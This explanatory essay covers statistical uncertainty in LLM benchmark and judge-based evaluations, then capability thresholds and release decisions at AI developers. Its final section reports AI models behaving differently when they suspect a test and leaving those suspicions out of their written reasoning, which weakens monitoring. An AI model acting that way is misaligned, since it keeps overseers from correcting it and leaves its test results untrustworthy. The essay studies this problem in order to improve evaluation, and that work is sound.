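Stable estimates are useful when each attempt costs hundreds of dollars, but they are not necessarily accurate. When data are scarce, priors and pooling both keep an estimate stable even if it is wrong. Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent when one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. With few data, both intervals can be wide enough for this to happen even if the models differ considerably.

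### Why more data can make an interval less reliable

Adding questions does nothing to reduce the error from using one prompt wording or one LLM judge. If an evaluator averages over N questions, V prompt wordings and J judges, the variance of the score is roughly

question variance/N + prompt variance/V + judge variance/J

An ordinary interval includes only the first term. As N grows, the interval narrows around the score that one prompt and judge would give, which may differ from the average over all reasonable prompts and judges. The table shows how often an ordinary 95 per cent interval would contain that average if the choice of prompt and judge shifted a score of about 80 per cent by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points.

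| Questions | Interval | Contains the average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ± 5.5 points | 89% |
| 2,000 | ± 1.8 points | 58% |
| 20,000 | ± 0.6 points | 22% |

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. Three LLM judges scored 4,676 of these comparisons, each using five prompt wordings. The experiment tested how often confidence intervals contained the average across all three judges and five prompts. Ordinary intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained this average only 78 per cent of the time. Intervals that included variation between prompts and judges contained it at least 95 per cent of the time. The average came from the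 LLM judges' scores, so it could still differ from people's opinions.

Averaging over the panel brought the verdicts closer to human votes. Agreement with individual voters rose from 67.0 to 72.5 per cent when the judges rated responses on a scale from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3 to 69.6 per cent when they chose between the two responses directly.

The main source of variation depends on the test. Messing analysed 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the three judges accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in the average safety score, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 17 per cent. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5 per cent. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by an estimated 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. Adding more prompts and repeating every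 judgment eight times would cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance and prompt wording for less than 3 per cent. These figures exclude a fifth prompt that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, which led to many cut-off responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70 per cent. Messing excluded that prompt because it did not measure the same thing as the others, and this kind of decision can affect the result more than the statistical model does.

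Developers can also exploit the variation by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score, which is then subject to the optimizer's curse. Messing cites a report that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its release. If 27 equally good variants were scored by one LLM judge instead of human voters, the top-scoring one would gain an average of 56 points on the site's Elo scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduces this to 32. Increasing the number of comparisons to 3,464 per model would still leave a projected gain of 41 points with the single judge, compared with 7 when averaging over the judges and prompts.

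### How many raters a reliable comparison needs

Human ratings introduce a similar error, because a different group of raters might have favoured another model. Benchmark designers commonly collect three to five ratings per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) investigates how many are needed to distinguish reliably between two models.

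They resampled real ratings to simulate two models, one that matched the raters' behaviour and one with 30 per cent of its responses altered at random. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings at which a significance test (p < 0.05) could tell the two apart, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that total. In one dataset, DICES, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations for safety. In another, raters judged social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. The table gives the best number of raters per item, with the total number of ratings in brackets.

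| Measure | DICES | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on majority labels | 40 (5,000) | 1 (2,500) |
| F1 on majority labels | 40 (2,500) | 1 (1,000) |
| Average gap in vote shares | 100 (1,000) | 20 (1,000) |
| Jensen-Shannon distance between vote shares | 100 (1,000) | 10 (1,000) |

On DICES, the measures that compare vote shares needed fewer total ratings than accuracy did, but many more raters per conversation. With 1,000 ratings and 100 raters per conversation, the test covers only ten conversations, so it gives little evidence of how the models would do on other topics. The best number of raters could also be higher than 100, which was the largest number tested.

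The low figures for toxicity may be misleading. When Pandita and colleagues kept only five of the DICES raters, the results resembled those for the toxicity data, and they suspect this is because both had few raters. Drawing 20 ratings from a handful of people repeats the same opinions, so the resampling could not show the benefit of recruiting more people.

Earlier work by the same group had suggested that more than ten raters per item and at most 1,000 ratings in total were enough. It treated each rating as independent, although a strict rater lowers the scores of every item they judge. Accounting for this in the toxicity data raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The adjustment requires knowing which ratings came from the same person, which many public datasets do not record.

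### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An LLM judge's mistakes can shift a pass rate as well as making it less certain. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of correct responses (its sensitivity) and rejects 80 per cent of incorrect ones (its specificity). If the true pass rate is θ, the expected observed rate is

0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ) = 0.2 + 0.7θ

Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adopt from a 1978 method for medical tests:

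θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed rate of 0.66 implies a true rate of 0.46/0.7, also about 0.66, because the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected responses almost cancel out. An observed rate of 0.80 implies a true rate of 0.60/0.7, or about 0.86, and one of 0.40 implies about 0.29. The judge therefore underrates good models and overrates poor ones, which shrinks the gap between two models by 30 per cent.

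Evaluators have to estimate the judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human labels, which adds uncertainty. Suppose they have 200 test responses, an observed rate of 80 per cent, and human labels for another 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives the corrected rate of 86 per cent a standard error of 5.5 points and an interval of about 75 to 97 per cent. With unlimited test responses but the same human labels, the standard error would still be 3.8 points.

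Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, treating human votes as the truth and using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99 per cent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. For all seven judges they examined on this benchmark, ignoring the judge and averaging the same number of human labels would have given a more precise estimate. Under their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can improve on the human labels alone only if both exceed about 85 per cent.

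The correction remains valid even if the test responses are better or worse on average than the labelled ones, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may differ between models. Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 60 per cent, but the second writes more persuasive wrong answers, so the judge rejects only 60 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 80 per cent of the first model's. The observed pass rates are 62 and 70 per cent. Correcting both with a specificity of 80 per cent gives 60 and 71 per cent, which widens the second model's false lead from 8 points to 11. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators justify any reuse of calibration data across models, and warns that even a small remaining bias can produce a false winner when models are nearly tied.

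In *LLM judges on trial*, the UK AI Security Institute suggests estimating the judge's errors and the models' abilities in a single Bayesian analysis. The grader is one of the factors that predict a score, so the analysis can estimate how much the score depends on whether a person or an LLM gave it.

### Ranking models without human labels

Without human labels, evaluators can't work out the models' true pass rates, but they may still be able to rank the models. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that pass-or-fail verdicts are enough to rank them if the judge has the same error rates for every model and accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The observed pass rate then rises with the true one, so both give the same ranking.

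With three or more possible scores, this no longer holds in general. Suppose a judge gives two models the following scores:

| Model | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 50% | 2.4 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 60% | 2.3 |

If the judge is accurate, A is better. But if the judge gives a 3 to half the answers that deserve a 2, then 80 per cent of A's answers deserve a 2 and 10 per cent deserve a 3. The true averages are then 2.0 for A and 2.2 for B, so B is better. Both explanations fit the scores, and collecting more scores from this judge can't show which is correct.

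Vossler and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian model with prior distributions for the judge's errors. Evaluators can vary these priors to see whether the ranking changes, and can also allow the errors to differ between the models being ranked. They tested the method on five benchmarks. The table shows how often its 95 per cent intervals for a model's rank contained the true rank, compared with intervals from a bootstrap that treats the judges' scores as correct.

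| Benchmark | Bootstrap | Bayesian, constant errors | Bayesian, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 72% | 85% | 85% |
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| TLDR (summaries) | 73% | 92% | 92% |
| MTBench (conversation) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 54% | 56% | 72% |

The Bayesian intervals were more reliable on four of the five benchmarks, although they often still fell short of 95 per cent. The rankings themselves improved less. On GPQA, the correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.72 to 0.82, but on MMLU Pro it fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.82. (Both figures are for the version with constant errors.)

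### Effects on published conclusions

Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, is the clearest case of a better interval undermining a published comparison. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and instructions), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

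The leaderboard's intervals may still be accurate for performance on those 89 tasks with one harness. The reanalysis shows they can't support the claim that one model is better than its neighbour in the ranking at command-line work in general. It doesn't show that the two models are equally good, since their intervals can overlap even when a direct comparison finds a difference.

There is less evidence so far that the other methods change published results. When Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, HiBayES and ordinary t-tests gave similar differences on individual benchmarks. Lee and colleagues found that raw LLM verdicts could put the Chatbot Arena models in the wrong order and that their correction helped restore the right one, but human votes had already established that order. Pandita and colleagues worked with simulated models, so they had no published ranking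 to overturn.

Studies that change the data or the pipeline directly have found more reversals. Messing cites Huang and colleagues, who changed the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena by removing 0.003 per cent of the human votes. Messing also cites Baumann and colleagues, who retested hypotheses with labels from language models and found that 31 per cent led to incorrect conclusions when the model or prompt varied. A researcher who chose the model and prompt deliberately could have reversed the direction of 68 per cent of the statistically significant effects.

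## Thresholds and release decisions

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide from test results which safeguards it needs. Most leading developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. Its second, CB-2, covers models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.

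No single test measures such an ability. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used automated tests, experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. It published the results in September 2026 in a system card, a developer's account of a model's tests and safeguards. The evidence includes scores, intervals and opinions, but the card's summary gives only a finding for each threshold, with no probability that the model has crossed it.

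### What each error costs

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. If the developer leaves them out, the expected cost is p · M, where M is the cost of a missed danger. If the developer adds them, the expected cost is (1 − p) · F, where F is the cost of a false alarm, such as blocked research and delayed products. Safeguards are warranted when

p · M > (1 − p) · F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M)

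The cut-off probability of danger is 1/21, or about 5 per cent, if a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad.

A developer who reports whichever answer is more probable is using a 50 per cent cut-off, regardless of how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the chance of danger is 10 per cent, and leaving out needed safeguards is 20 times as bad as adding unneeded ones. The developer would report "not dangerous", but leaving out the safeguards has an expected loss of 2F, compared with 0.9F for adding them, where F is the loss from adding unneeded safeguards.

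The cut-off also depends on the precaution. If safeguards would prevent only half the harm, it rises to 1/11, or 9 per cent. For withholding the model, the cut-off is 20 per cent if withholding a harmless model is five times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards. A 10 per cent chance of danger would then justify safeguards but not withholding the model, so one yes-or-no finding is not enough to make both decisions.

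### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology shows how much a yes-or-no result can leave out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use leading mid-2025 AI models without their safety filters. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks.

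The main measure was whether participants completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, and the difference is not statistically significant. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

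The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the lower rate they observed, a conventional significance test, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent, would have missed a doubling of the odds of success about 64 per cent of the time. That is the wrong balance if missed dangers do more harm than false alarms.

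Hong and colleagues then fitted a single Bayesian model to all five tasks. The group with AI had done better on four of them, so these estimates tend to favor that group instead. The table's last column is calculated from the published intervals, assuming the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed.

| Analysis | Ratio | 95% interval | Chance that AI helped | Chance that AI at least doubled success |
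|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, planned test | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 | – | – |
| Core tasks, Bayesian | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 | 78% | about 7% |
| A typical task, Bayesian | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 | 86% | about 13% |

Suppose a developer decides that doubling novices' success would be dangerous. Both Bayesian estimates put the chance of such an increase above 5 per cent, so safeguards are warranted at a cost ratio of 20, even though the planned test found no significant difference. If the developer sets the limit at tripling instead, the chance falls to 1 per cent or less, and safeguards are not warranted. The decision therefore depends as much on the level of help considered dangerous as on the data. The words "significantly help" in Anthropic's threshold leave unclear whether a ratio of 1.4 would count.

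The Bayesian analysis deserves less weight than a planned one, because Hong and colleagues added it after completion rates turned out to be low. It is still somewhat reassuring, since a ratio above 2.6 looks unlikely for these models and users. However, the group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

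### How much risk developers accept

A developer's tolerance for risk determines where the limit belongs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is that a company should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then choose measurable warning signs and specify how well its safeguards must work once a model reaches them.

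All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining their risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. These scores cover written commitments in 2025, and a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders cannot easily examine that tolerance.

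A company could publish a precise risk tolerance and still have no accepted way to show that its model meets it. In established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, then estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and compares them with the criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that emerging AI safety practices often do not fit this process, and that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus.

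Aviation has both a numerical safety threshold and a way to check it. Under US and European certification guidance for large airliners, a catastrophic failure condition should occur, on average, less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause one. Establishing this rate by test flights alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so engineers instead combine the failure rates of components. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

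This calculation is hard to copy for AI because safeguard failures are not independent. A single technique might defeat several safeguards at once, and attackers look for such techniques. A capability threshold also differs from an aviation limit because it concerns what a model can do, while the frequency of harm also depends on how many people try to misuse the model and how well the safeguards work.

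Some AI thresholds include numbers. Anthropic's threshold for automating research includes a sustained doubling of the pace of its AI progress. The coding company Magic has a cyber threshold that is only partly numerical. It combines a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new vulnerabilities with a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

### When a threshold cannot be ruled out

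When developers cannot tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold, they often act as though it has. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as High capability, the level at which OpenAI's biological safeguards apply.

This approach continued in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and applied the matching protections to it, as it had to earlier models. It did the same for Claude Opus 5.5, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

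When a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to act before the evidence is conclusive. But neither company's label includes the probability that led to the decision. A model that clearly has the capability and one that only might have it can both be "treated as" having it.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, its higher threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still restricted access to some advanced biological capabilities. It gave similar reasons for Opus 5.5 and again kept the extra safeguards.

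The LessWrong essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that thresholds defined by complete weapons development bias developers toward finding that a model hasn't crossed them. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so the evidence that a model has crossed the threshold is always incomplete, and a developer can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to a single missing or uncertain step. The essay proposes keeping the high thresholds but adding earlier warning levels based on measurable trial results, such as how long people take to finish a task or how much human correction a model needs. Developers would commit to these levels before seeing the results.

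Thresholds are still difficult to set. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated test of laboratory automation. OpenAI had not yet set even an indicative threshold for a concerning result, so it could measure the model's performance but could not say what that performance implied for safeguards.

Direct evidence is easier to get in cybersecurity, where testers can demonstrate an attack on a real program without harming anyone. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), expert-led testing found the model could discover unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and build working attacks on them. A working attack is strong evidence of capability, but testers may fail to produce one only because they did not find the right approach.

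### A probability model for cyber risk

Even a demonstrated capability does not show how much harm will follow. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) proposes estimating that harm with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probability depends on the variables pointing to it. The paper's case study is phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent messages to steal information or money.

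A very small network for phishing might contain these invented probabilities:

- There is a 30 per cent chance that the model makes phishing much more effective.
- There is a 60 per cent chance that email filters adapt in time.
- If the model helps attackers, losses have a 10 per cent chance of exceeding a stated limit when filters adapt and a 50 per cent chance when they don't.
- If the model does not help attackers, losses have a 2 per cent chance of exceeding the limit.

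The chance that losses exceed the limit is then

0.3 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.092

or about 9 per cent. If a better evaluation reduced the first probability from 30 to 10 per cent, the total would fall to 4.4 per cent, just below the cut-off of 1/21. Anyone who disputes the result can see which number they disagree with and what evidence would change it.

The example also shows the method's weakness, because the decision depends on a probability that may be little more than an expert's guess. The network's main advantage is that it makes such guesses visible. Jackson and colleagues want benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model cause harm) and other evaluations to supply the probabilities. They acknowledge that the networks have important limitations and do not propose a single definitive threshold.

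### Bright lines and probabilities

A bright line is a fixed rule, such as "if a model passes this test, we will add these safeguards". Outsiders can check whether a company kept that promise much more easily than they can check its claim that the chance of catastrophe is 4 per cent. A company under commercial pressure could also persuade itself to lower its estimate from 6 per cent to 4. Checking the company's calibration would offer little protection, because that requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and catastrophes are too rare to provide them.

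Even forecasts that people can check may be poor. Before the results of the novice trial were known, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The actual rates were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. One trial is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but this error was large enough to change a decision.

A bright line defined by words such as "significantly" is open to argument, and a company can move it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects to Anthropic raising its threshold for novel weapons from significantly helping threat actors to substituting for world-leading specialists. Outsiders could at least see that change because the earlier definition was public, whereas an unpublished probability could shift without anyone outside the company noticing.

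Anthropic now also relies less on such thresholds. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. An overall assessment can consider more evidence, but it gives outsiders fewer fixed commitments to check.

A fixed rule can also take uncertainty into account. Suppose a developer commits in advance to adding safeguards unless the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the success ratio is below 2. In the planned analysis of the novice trial, the upper end was 2.62, so the developer would add the safeguards. Under this rule, a small, inconclusive trial leads to caution, whereas a rule that requires a significant increase before safeguards are added would let the same trial count in favour of release. The interval rule also gives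 the developer a reason to collect more data. If 6 per cent of each group succeeded, the trial would need about 250 people per group to bring the upper end below 2, compared with the 76 or 77 it actually had.

### Models that suspect a test

An interval reflects how much results vary in the test, but a model may behave differently in situations it identifies as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of realistic situations that it does not identify as tests, and never in those that it does. If it identifies 90 per cent of the test situations as tests, testers will observe a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent. More tests of the same kind will narrow the interval around 0.1 per cent, although the rate is ten times higher in use that the model does not identify as a test.

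In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found evidence in 43 per cent of audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. These percentages do not show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

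Excluding the cases in which the model suspected a test would give a more realistic error bar. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the model suspected a test in 430 of them, only 570 show how it behaves without suspicion, and the upper limit rises to about 0.5 per cent. Even that limit holds only if evaluators detected every case of suspicion and the remaining tests resemble real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its assessment's limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

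Detecting when a model suspects it is being tested may become harder. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Evaluators commonly read a model's written reasoning for signs of its plans. If the model leaves its suspicions out of that reasoning, they lose one of the simplest ways to count them. Replaying real conversations reduces the problem, since OpenAI's models rarely classified its simulated deployments as tests. But developers can't use past conversations to test dangerous situations that have not yet arisen.
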